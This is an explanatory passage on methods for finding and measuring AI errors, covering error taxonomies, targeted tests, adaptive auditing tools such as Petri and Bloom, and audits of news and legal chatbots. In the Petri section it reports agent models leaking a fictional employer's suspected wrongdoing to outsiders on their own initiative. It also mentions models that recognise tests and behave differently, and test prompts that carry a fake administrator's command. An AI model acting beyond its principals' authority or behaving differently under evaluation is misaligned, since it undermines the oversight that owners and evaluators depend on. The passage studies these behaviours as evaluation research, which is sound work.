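The ErrorMap method gives a language model the question, the wrong response, the reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models. The model lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong response against each requirement, and writes a short label for the first major error. A language model then sorts the labels into categories, revises the categories as it processes more labels, and assigns every error to one of them. ErrorMap can repeat this sorting within a category to create subcategories.

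To build ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of error types, the researchers applied ErrorMap to results from 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or roughly 7,000 in all, and ended up with 17 types. The types that lead the list depend heavily on the tasks:

| Error type | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning and knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
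| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |

Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether models call software tools correctly, and eight concern medicine, so the first column doesn't show what a typical user will encounter. The order is uncertain too, because a second list in the same paper, also described as running from most to least prevalent, puts logical reasoning errors first.

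Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the first two types in the table. In one example of a missing element, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find every solution to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive whole numbers. It worked out all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one in its final answer. In an example of misinterpretation, DeepSeek-V3 was asked about a speech by Stalin on Russia's history of military defeats. It took the speech to be about technological prestige and linked it to Sputnik, but the answer key links it to the Warsaw Pact.

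"Neglected" is a little strong, since tests such as IFEval already measure whether models meet every stated requirement. Whether an element counts as missing also depends on the scorer's standard. When a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient. ErrorMap recorded a missing element because the reference answer also listed the inactive ingredients, which many users would not have wanted.

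The explanations are hard to verify. A second language model accepted about 91% of the analyses, but it might miss the same mistakes as the first. When the researchers reworded the instructions and inspected 100 pairs of resulting labels, a quarter of the pairs named different errors. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the mix of causes was similar to what people had found by hand, although the two methods could still have disagreed about individual cases.

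A plausible explanation can also be false. If the answer key is wrong, an analyst model that relies on it may report a mistake the system never made. Konforti and colleagues describe a classifier that misjudged the sex of a group of women in a dataset of faces. Two methods that rely on separate language or image models produced the words "native" and "man" as explanations for the group. A developer who acted on either word could waste time or introduce a new bias.

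### Failure profiles across models

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them. Two tasks that the same models fail and the same models pass would fall into the same cluster even if one is about chemistry and the other about arithmetic. Saban ran 18 models on tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. The method sorted these into 25 clusters, and GPT-5.4 read five examples from each cluster to name it. A model's failure profile is its failure rate on each cluster.

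To test whether the taxonomy applies to new models, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and tried to recover the missing model's profile. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, the estimated order of the model's weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order. The correlation was 0.64 with 50 tasks spread over the benchmarks and 0.34 with 50 random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks did slightly better than spreading them over the clusters.

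Saban also predicted which clusters a left-out model would mostly fail, without running it on any of them, by copying the profile of the most similar model. The predictions had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC here is the probability that a cluster the model mostly failed had a higher predicted failure rate than one it mostly passed.

Much of the structure may come from faulty scoring, however. All four recent models failed the same 836 of the 1,253 tasks, and 809 of those came from two benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programs). On one cluster of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the time, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed only 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to know so much less about business. A fault in the new checking software is a more likely explanation, because Saban used it to score the recent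 models but took the older models' results from a public leaderboard.

Such a fault would also make the predictions look better than they are. Models graded by the same faulty scorer would be marked wrong on the same tasks, so each model's results would predict the others' well. A method that averages several similar models had an AUC between 0.947 and 1.000 for the six models that Saban scored directly, but only 0.51 for the older Yi-34B. Saban attributes the gap to fuller data on the six. Rescoring MMLU and MBPP would help show whether the scorer was at fault.

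The clusters' names are less reliable than the clusters themselves. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, classified only 54.7% of sampled tasks as fitting their cluster's name. The figure was 93.3% for the arithmetic clusters but 30% for parts of the largest cluster. Saban replies that the taxonomy is useful whatever the names are, which is true for choosing test questions, but a developer needs accurate names to know what to fix.

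### Wrong answers and missing answers

Suppose two systems each have a 10% error rate on 100 questions. The first gives ten wrong answers, which its user has to find among 100 that all look finished. The second returns nothing or stops mid-sentence ten times. These failures are easy to notice, and the 90 answers it completes are all correct. If it stopped because it reached an output length limit, raising the limit might fix most of the failures.

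A single error rate can hide a shift from missing answers to wrong ones, like the one in the *Nature* study described earlier. An evaluator can reveal the shift by reporting the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers separately.

ErrorAtlas only partly separates these forms. Its category for missing elements covers answers that leave out a detail, but one of its subdivisions also includes empty outputs. Empty responses became a separate category when the researchers rebuilt the taxonomy from a larger sample with reworded instructions. Another category, inappropriate refusal, has a subdivision for the opposite error, in which a model answers a request it should have refused. ErrorMap also needs a response that shows some reasoning, so it can do little to explain why an answer is blank.

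Answer selection errors, 4.4% of the total in ErrorAtlas, include cases in which the model reasoned correctly but then picked the wrong letter. On a multiple-choice exam, such a mistake counts the same as not knowing the subject, but someone who reads the explanation would still learn the right answer.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose an evaluator examines 40 slices that are unrelated to a system's errors and flags any slice whose error rate is above average at a 5% significance threshold. Each slice has a 5% chance of being flagged, so on average

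40 × 0.05 = 2

slices will look bad by chance. If the slices are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of slices, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real problems harder to detect. If the average error rate is 10% and each slice has 100 cases, flagging a slice takes 16 errors at the original threshold and 21 at the corrected one. The original threshold would flag a slice with a true error rate of 18% about three times in four, and the corrected one would flag it about one time in four.

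An automated search over ten attributes with four tags each can cover 40 slices with one tag, 720 with two and 7,680 with three. HiBug2 accepts slices as small as ten images, and a system with a 10% error rate has a 7% chance of making three or more errors on ten random images. Some of the 500 slices reported for CLIP could therefore have high error rates by chance, though this is less likely for the larger ones.

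Researchers can also be misled if they test a group on the same results they used to form it. Saban also applied FailureScope to 363 conversation tasks and found a cluster of 11 on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed less often than four other models. Saban calls this a real signal because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the published intervals do overlap, at 40.0% to 91.5% for Sonnet and 74.1% to 100% for a model that failed all 11 tasks. Even a clear gap would be weak evidence, because FailureScope had grouped those tasks partly by their pattern of passes and failures. Saban is more cautious about a cluster of ten tasks on which only DeepSeek succeeded, and treats it as a hypothesis for a larger study.

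### Checking a pattern on fresh data

An evaluator can avoid this circularity by splitting the record in two, finding slices in one half and measuring their error rates in the other. If two of the 40 unrelated slices look bad in the first half, each has only a 5% chance of being flagged again in the second. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the error rate in a slice that really is bad, because chance has usually inflated the rate that led the evaluator to choose it.

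Tjuatja and Neubig drew their groups from the same text that had trained the autoencoder, but they also ran a small check on new text. They used the groups to predict whether Llama 2 13B or OLMo 2 13B would more often produce each of eight strings, such as tabs and web addresses. They then counted the strings in 500 new passages from each model. Six of the eight predictions were significant at the 5% level. All six remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results flagged, but only three do under the stricter Bonferroni correction for eight tests. This is decent evidence that some of the groups reflect real tendencies of the models, though the check covered only patterns simple enough to count.

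The other studies differed in what, if anything, they checked on new data. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on test comments, but for slices that people had already defined. Saban held out models but not tasks, so the results don't show how well the clusters would apply to new questions. Konforti and colleagues compared their groups with known slices, which is a good test of whether the method recovers those slices but can't confirm the unexpected groups they also report. A second language model checked ErrorMap's explanations, but it looked at the same failures as the first. Chen and colleagues predicted error slices beyond their validation images and report that performance fell by up to 64.6% on those slices, but a maximum doesn't show how often the predictions were right.

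Fresh data of the same kind still can't reveal a pattern that the dataset doesn't contain. If a test includes no handwritten forms, no method of grouping or labelling can show that the system fails on them. Errors that the scorer missed are also absent from the record. An evaluator who suspects either kind of failure has to look for it, usually by writing new cases.

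## Tests designed to provoke a suspected failure

A targeted test starts with a guess about when a system fails. GPT-5's two geography mistakes, for example, suggested that it associates cold places with the north. An evaluator could check this by writing 100 questions about which of two cities is further north, using only pairs in which the colder city is further south. Each question would have two versions, identical except that one adds a sentence giving the cities' average January temperatures. If the guess is right, GPT-5 should fail more often on the versions that include the temperatures.

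Suppose GPT-5 gets the same result on both versions of 75 out of 100 questions. Of the other 25, it fails 20 only with the temperatures and 5 only without them, so the temperatures raise its error rate by 15 percentage points. If the temperatures had no effect, each of those 25 questions would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

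The evaluator still has to narrow down the cause, because any extra sentence or number might have had the same effect. Replacing the temperatures with the cities' populations would test that. Another version could use pairs in which the colder city is further north. If the temperatures lower accuracy when they suggest the wrong city and raise it when they suggest the right one, the original guess becomes much more plausible.

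### From software testing to CheckList

Software engineers use a similar method, metamorphic testing, when they don't know what the correct output should be. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998. An engineer who is testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that

sin(x) = sin(π − x)

so the program should give the same result for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how two outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a known way. Many AI systems have such rules too. A program that assesses loan applications, for instance, shouldn't give an applicant a worse score because their income is higher and everything else is the same.

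In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted these ideas to language systems in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method called CheckList. Testers list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation or recognising names, and write up to three kinds of test for each:

- Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. A program that classifies opinions should call "I don't love the food" negative.
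- Invariance tests change something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and expect the same output.
- Directional tests make a change that should push the output one way. Adding an insult to a message shouldn't make the program rate it as more positive.

In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

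Invariance tests can miss errors because two matching outputs can both be wrong. A program that returned zero for every sine would satisfy the equation above. Testers therefore also need some cases with known answers.

### A red herring in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured the effect of a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The test had 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a full worked solution. A typical problem was 226 words long, and the red herring added about 37 more without changing the answer. Each problem had four versions, with or without the red herring and with or without a request for a complete explanation. Thirty-eight language models attempted each version five times, and another model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the answers.

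The models got 58.7% of the clean problems right and about 46% of the problems with a red herring. Adjusted for the model and the problem, the loss was 12.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 8 to 18). Akimitsu describes this as about a quarter of the correct answers, but it is closer to a fifth of the accuracy on the clean problems.

Thirty-seven of the 38 models were less accurate with the red herring, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, barely changed (up 0.2 points), but its overall accuracy was only average, so its stability was not a sign of skill. Models that reason by default before answering lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the loss from the red herring.

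The answers gave little sign of these errors. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, adding the red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share whose final answer followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models also used about as much text as without it and responded slightly faster. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer is complete and coherent would miss most of these errors, and so would software that flags unusually long or expensive responses.

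Akimitsu also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The red herring did most damage on the problems that a model had rated easiest in their clean form:

| Model's own rating | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, red herring | Loss in points | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
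| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Part of this pattern arises because a red herring can't worsen a model's results on a problem it never solves in its clean form. The last column shows that such problems are three times as common in the bottom row as in the top one. Across all the data, the loss fell by about 1.8 percentage points for each extra point of rated difficulty. Excluding the problems that a model never solved reduced this figure to about 1.4, which was no longer significant at the 5% level, and excluding those it solved less than half the time reduced it to 0.9. As a share of clean accuracy, the loss falls from 26% in the top row to 16% in the bottom one, a much smaller proportional drop than from 17.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

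Even so, the ratings are a poor guide to which answers need checking. Models had almost the same clean accuracy in the two easiest groups, and a company that reviewed only the problems its model rated hard would miss the most vulnerable ones. The evidence for "more confident" in Akimitsu's title is weaker. Models rated the problems with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.071). Rating a problem easy also differs from being confident in a particular answer to it.

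The experiment shows that these passages caused errors, but not why. Each passage made the problem both longer and more misleading, and there was no comparison version with 37 words of obviously unrelated text. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data, so readers have to request them to check that every passage is irrelevant. If a passage made a second reading of the problem reasonable, a defensible answer would be recorded as an error, as happened with the ambiguous airline rules in τ-bench.

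### Raising the pressure in steps

A test with one red herring measures the effect of a change at only one strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses five levels of strength. A language model rewrote each of 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 results. Six kinds of rewriting left the correct answer unchanged. They ranged from rewording the problem to adding instructions that conflicted with it, such as a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation or, at the top level, a supposed administrator's command. The seventh made the question unanswerable, and the right response was to say so.

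Asking a language model for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one. Golsefid therefore assigned most cases to a level by measuring how much of the text had actually changed. A model's collapse point for each kind of rewriting is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems:

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
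|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Extra background | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

When Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed, but Akimitsu's red herrings in graduate economics problems lowered nearly every model's performance. The economics is harder, and a passage written to mislead an economist may be more distracting than a stray fact in a word problem. Either difference could explain the contrast, so a result about irrelevant text in one subject may not hold in another.

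All four models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, usually doing the arithmetic and returning a number without pointing out the impossibility. Three of them flagged only 7–8% of these questions. The small model phi4-mini flagged 47%, even though it had the lowest accuracy on the original problems, so greater general ability didn't protect against this failure.

The instructions may have contributed, since they told every model to give its final numerical answer in a fixed format. They can't be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions the models correctly declined 92–95% of questions that lacked essential information. A matched version of the test that explicitly allowed "this can't be answered" would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

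The threshold for collapse depends on each model's starting accuracy, so o4-mini collapses if its accuracy drops below 78%, while phi4-mini's can fall as low as 58% before it counts as a collapse. The five levels of unanswerable question are different kinds of defect rather than degrees of severity. Level 3 questions are about something nobody can know yet, and level 5 questions have an impossible premise, so a collapse at level 3 doesn't mean that the model withstood a milder version of the same problem.

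A model can also score below the collapse threshold by chance. GPT-4o-mini's threshold was about 71%. If its true accuracy were 75% at every level and each level had 120 cases, it would have a 17% chance of scoring below the threshold at a given level and, if the levels were independent, about a 61% chance of doing so at least once. Publishing the accuracy at each level with an interval would avoid this problem.

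### Using each result to choose the next test

When there are too many possible cases to test, an evaluator can use the results so far to decide where to look next. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with HiBug2, does this for programs that generate images from text. Its system, FailureAtlas, combines 758 things, such as "dog" or "clock", with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "wooden" or "jumping", giving about 7.4 million plausible combinations. For each combination it tests, the system generates 25 images, and a vision-language model picks the words that best describe each image from a list of alternatives. A combination counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of those choices match the request.

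Two shortcuts reduce the testing needed. First, if an image generator can't draw a dog, the system doesn't test "jumping dog" or any other combination that includes a dog. This skips some combinations that would have worked, because an extra word occasionally makes a request easier, as when "red strawberry" is less ambiguous than "strawberry". Second, a small neural network learns from the results so far and predicts which untested combinations are most likely to fail. On the older image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search found 10,000 failures among about the first 12,500 combinations with two attributes, a hit rate of about 80%, compared with 44% for all the two-attribute combinations it tested.

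FailureAtlas found 247,430 failing combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo, a newer model. SDXL Turbo failed on fewer of the 758 things when they appeared alone (91, compared with 162), but because it passed more of the simple requests, the search went on to test more of the complicated ones. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how often either model would disappoint a user. Some borderline failures may also be mistakes by the scorer, which agreed with people on 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes.

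Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an adaptive search for unwanted behaviour in conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to create. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the model under test calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts. The first release included 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic used to test 14 models.

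Petri's auditors found cases where models acting as autonomous agents reported a fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers identified four possible influences on this behaviour and varied them systematically across several models. Models were much more likely to contact outsiders when told to pursue a goal on their own than when they answered to a user. They were also more likely to do so when the organisation's leaders were involved. Ominous remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" measurably affected only two models.

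The fourth influence was whether the organisation had done anything wrong. In one harmless version, a company dumped clean water into the ocean. According to the documents, this was safe but staff should keep it quiet. Models reported such companies less often, but some still did. This suggests that they were responding partly to how much the story resembled a cover-up. That would have been hard to discover from the original transcripts alone.

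In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Independence matters because the models tested with Petri had included Anthropic's own. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 as a judge also rated OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did.

### Existence and prevalence

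A search that finds a failure proves that the failure can happen, but doesn't show how common it is, because the search favours cases that are likely to fail. The 80% hit rate in FailureAtlas measures how well the search works, because a better search would have a higher hit rate on the same image generator.

Petri's average scores have the same limitation. Suppose ten of its 111 seed instructions give a model an opportunity to deceive the user, and the model does so in five of them. Its deception rate is 5/111, or 4.5%. If researchers add 70 seeds that don't give it that opportunity, the rate falls to 5/181, or 2.8%, though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and acknowledges that the share of seeds that could bring out any given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores to compare models, not as absolute rates.

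Bloom, a companion tool, comes closer to measuring a rate. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates many situations that might bring it out, runs each one, and has a judge model score how strongly the behaviour appears. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on ten odd behaviours, each produced by giving a Claude model hidden instructions. The tool distinguished the altered models from the normal ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

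The elicitation rate still depends on the testing tool as well as the model being tested. In one comparison, the researchers kept the situations the same and changed only the model that simulated the user and the tools. With Claude Opus 4.1 in that role, scores for one planted trait were about six points higher in the altered model than in the normal one. With GPT-5, the gap was about one point. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true rates of these behaviours are generally unknown, so Bloom's figures can't be checked against them.

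Sometimes it is enough to know that a failure can happen. One reproducible case in which an agent deletes a database is a good reason to restrict its permissions, however rare such cases are. A weakness that an attacker could find and exploit repeatedly also matters regardless of its rate. But a buyer can't use a list of discovered failures to estimate how often a system will make mistakes on ordinary work.

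### Turning targeted samples into a rate

An evaluator can recover a rate from a targeted test if the evaluator knows how much more often each kind of case appears in the test than in use. The method is importance weighting. If p(x) is the probability of case x in use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and fᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it succeeds. Cases that the evaluator has over-represented count for less, and under-represented ones count for more.

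Suppose 1% of the requests to a customer-service system rest on an impossible premise, such as a refund for an order that never existed. An evaluator tests 500 of these requests and 500 ordinary ones:

| Kind of request | Share in use | Share of test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible premise | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 300 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 5 | 9.9 |

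The system failed 305 of 1,000 tests, but its estimated error rate in use is (6.0 + 9.9)/1,000, or about 1.6%. This is the same calculation as the average over slices in the first section.

The estimate isn't very precise because most of it comes from five failures on ordinary requests. Its standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.40 expected from 1,000 requests chosen at random. Targeting improves precision only when the targeted cases account for most of the failures. If ordinary requests never failed, the targeted test would estimate the overall rate about 11 times as precisely as the random one. But testing 500 ordinary requests without a failure wouldn't establish that they never fail, since by the rule of three their error rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

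Uesato and colleagues applied the method to AI agents in 2018, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their agents controlled a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, and failed so rarely that random testing could miss the failures. Earlier versions of the same agents, saved during training, failed more often, so the researchers used them to train a network to predict failures. They used its predictions to choose difficult situations for the finished agents, then weighted the results to correct for this selection. This estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The approach works best if a finished agent tends to fail in the same situations as its earlier versions.

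In 2023 Feng and colleagues applied the idea to a real automated car, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The car drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles that had learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The researchers report that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They could calculate the weights from recordings of ordinary traffic, which show how often drivers make such manoeuvres. The methods described earlier for rare failures of language models weight a model's possible outputs in much the same way, using output probabilities that are available to anyone with full access to the model.

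The probability of a particular request or conversation is much harder to obtain. A company can estimate it from its own customers' logs, but an outside auditor usually has no such logs. Nobody knows how often a scenario that Petri's auditor invented, or a graduate economics problem with a misleading paragraph, comes up in real use. An office could turn Akimitsu's result into a rate for its own problems only if it knew what share of them contain such passages, and only if those passages were about as misleading as Akimitsu's.

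### Failures that targeted tests miss

Importance weighting can't correct for a case that the test had no chance of including (q(x) = 0). Such a case adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs and however badly the system handles it. Targeted tests depend on someone thinking of the right factor, and even automated searches have this limit. FailureAtlas can't find an error that involves two objects, because it only tests one object at a time. Petri relies on people for good seed instructions, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Random samples of real work complement these tests, because they can include cases that nobody suspected.

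Invented cases may also be unrealistic. Anthropic compared the messages written by Petri's auditors with messages from real users and found that the auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked nearly six times as many questions. Some models recognise such tests and behave differently. Even if a model doesn't recognise the test, a failure in a contrived situation may never occur in a natural one.

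Making test cases more realistic can change the results unexpectedly. When Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more lifelike, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane material, and some models missed them. The lower score was therefore not clear evidence of better behaviour. Anthropic reports that a newer add-on can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in actual use. That should make the setting more realistic, though someone still has to invent the events.

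A developer can also fix a model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose a developer trains a model on all 60 of the economics problems until the red herrings no longer affect it. The model may have learned to ignore irrelevant passages or just memorized the 60 answers, and the developer can't tell which by running the same test again. Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could cause new failures, which suggests how narrow a repair might be.

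A developer can guard against this by keeping some cases out of the repair and writing new ones afterwards. The new cases should differ in more than wording. For red herrings, they might cover other subjects and put the irrelevant material in a table or an earlier message. The developer also needs to rerun the clean problems, since a model that has learned to ignore extra information might start to ignore details that matter.

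Despite these limits, a known failure mode is useful even without a rate or a repair, because a company can watch for it or keep such cases away from the system. In the customer-service example, suppose a filter catches 90% of the requests with an impossible premise and sends them to a person. It also wrongly sends on 2% of ordinary requests. The system's errors then fall from 1.59% of all requests to

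0.01 × 0.1 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.03%

and staff handle about 2.9% of requests, some of which they will also get wrong. The saving is largest when the failures are severe, since the same filter would be well worth its cost if each impossible refund lost the company thousands of dollars.

This remedy requires a way to recognise the dangerous cases beforehand. A program can easily check whether an order exists or a form is handwritten, but recognising an irrelevant paragraph in an economics problem is much harder, because it takes a good part of the understanding needed to solve the problem. Since the wrong answers in Akimitsu's experiment looked much like right ones, the remaining options are to check the system's answers against an independent solution or not to use it for such work.

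## Errors recorded in systems in use

A group of European media organisations runs ChatEurope, a news site whose chatbot answers questions about the EU from a curated collection of articles. Users sent it about 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. ChatEurope (2026), a review of that period, reports that the chatbot works well when the articles contain the answer, but that many users want advice about their own situation, which news articles can't give. Test questions written from the articles would not have revealed this problem, because the articles would have answered all of them.

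Records of real use show which tasks people bring to a system and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. They don't supply an error rate by themselves, because most users never record whether an answer was right. An outside auditor can put questions to a product and score the answers, but the error rate applies to the questions the auditor chose. A developer can score a sample of its own users' conversations, but outsiders can rarely check the result. Incident databases collect reports of actual harm but usually don't record how much people used the system.

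### Audits of answers about the news

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised an audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters put the same 30 questions, chosen from those audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a judgement that the cited source doesn't contain). For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues.

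EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Counting lesser issues as well raises the overall figure from 45% to 81%. Much of the 45% comes from one product:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
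| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. The rate also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and contested opinions.

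The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often a typical user gets a false answer about the news. The 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions, all weighted equally. Every request also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would ask for this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The journalists may also have applied different standards. DW, the German international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers it reviewed, which could reflect worse answers or stricter marking. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences and used the results to call for regulation.

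In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one. This study switched to the assistants' free versions, which are usually weaker, so the comparison may understate the progress. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3% to 0.5%.

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters want to continue the research on a rolling basis. Other organisations ran audits in 2026, but they used different questions and scorers, so the results don't show a trend.

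Forum AI, a start-up, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so any grading mistakes affect that figure.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. The test used ten false claims that were spreading online. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its prompts imitate an innocent user, an ideologue who asks leading questions, and a propagandist who wants false content. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods when NPR and NewsGuard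 tested them with a different set of queries in August. Neither result shows how often users receive false claims, because that depends on how many users write prompts like the propagandist's.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right but that some changed from day to day. Several chatbots said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2022, and on others correctly said 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A single-day audit would miss errors that arise when the correct answer changes but a chatbot keeps giving the old one.

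### Audits of legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that look up cases and write an answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested three such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it, and found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%.

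Two of the tools had almost the same hallucination rate, about 17%. But one answered 65% of the questions accurately, while the other gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show that the first would save a lawyer far more work.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites an earlier study in which general-purpose language models did worse, answering 58–82% of case-law questions incorrectly. The products in both studies have since changed, so these figures are a poor guide to current tools. Magesh and colleagues also included questions with false premises, which may be less common in a lawyer's ordinary work.

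### Developers' measurements of real traffic

OpenAI has published factual error rates for prompts that represent ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning its use by real customers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers two versions of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and two older models. For two of the four, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives results on three public benchmarks:

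| Model | Wrong claims, production | Answers with a major error, production | Wrong claims, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 0.7–1.0% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 4.5–5.7% |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | not given |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made wrong claims 4.5 to 6.4 times as often in production as on the benchmarks. The benchmarks also overstated the model's improvement over o3, whose error rate was about six times as high on the benchmarks but less than three times as high in production.

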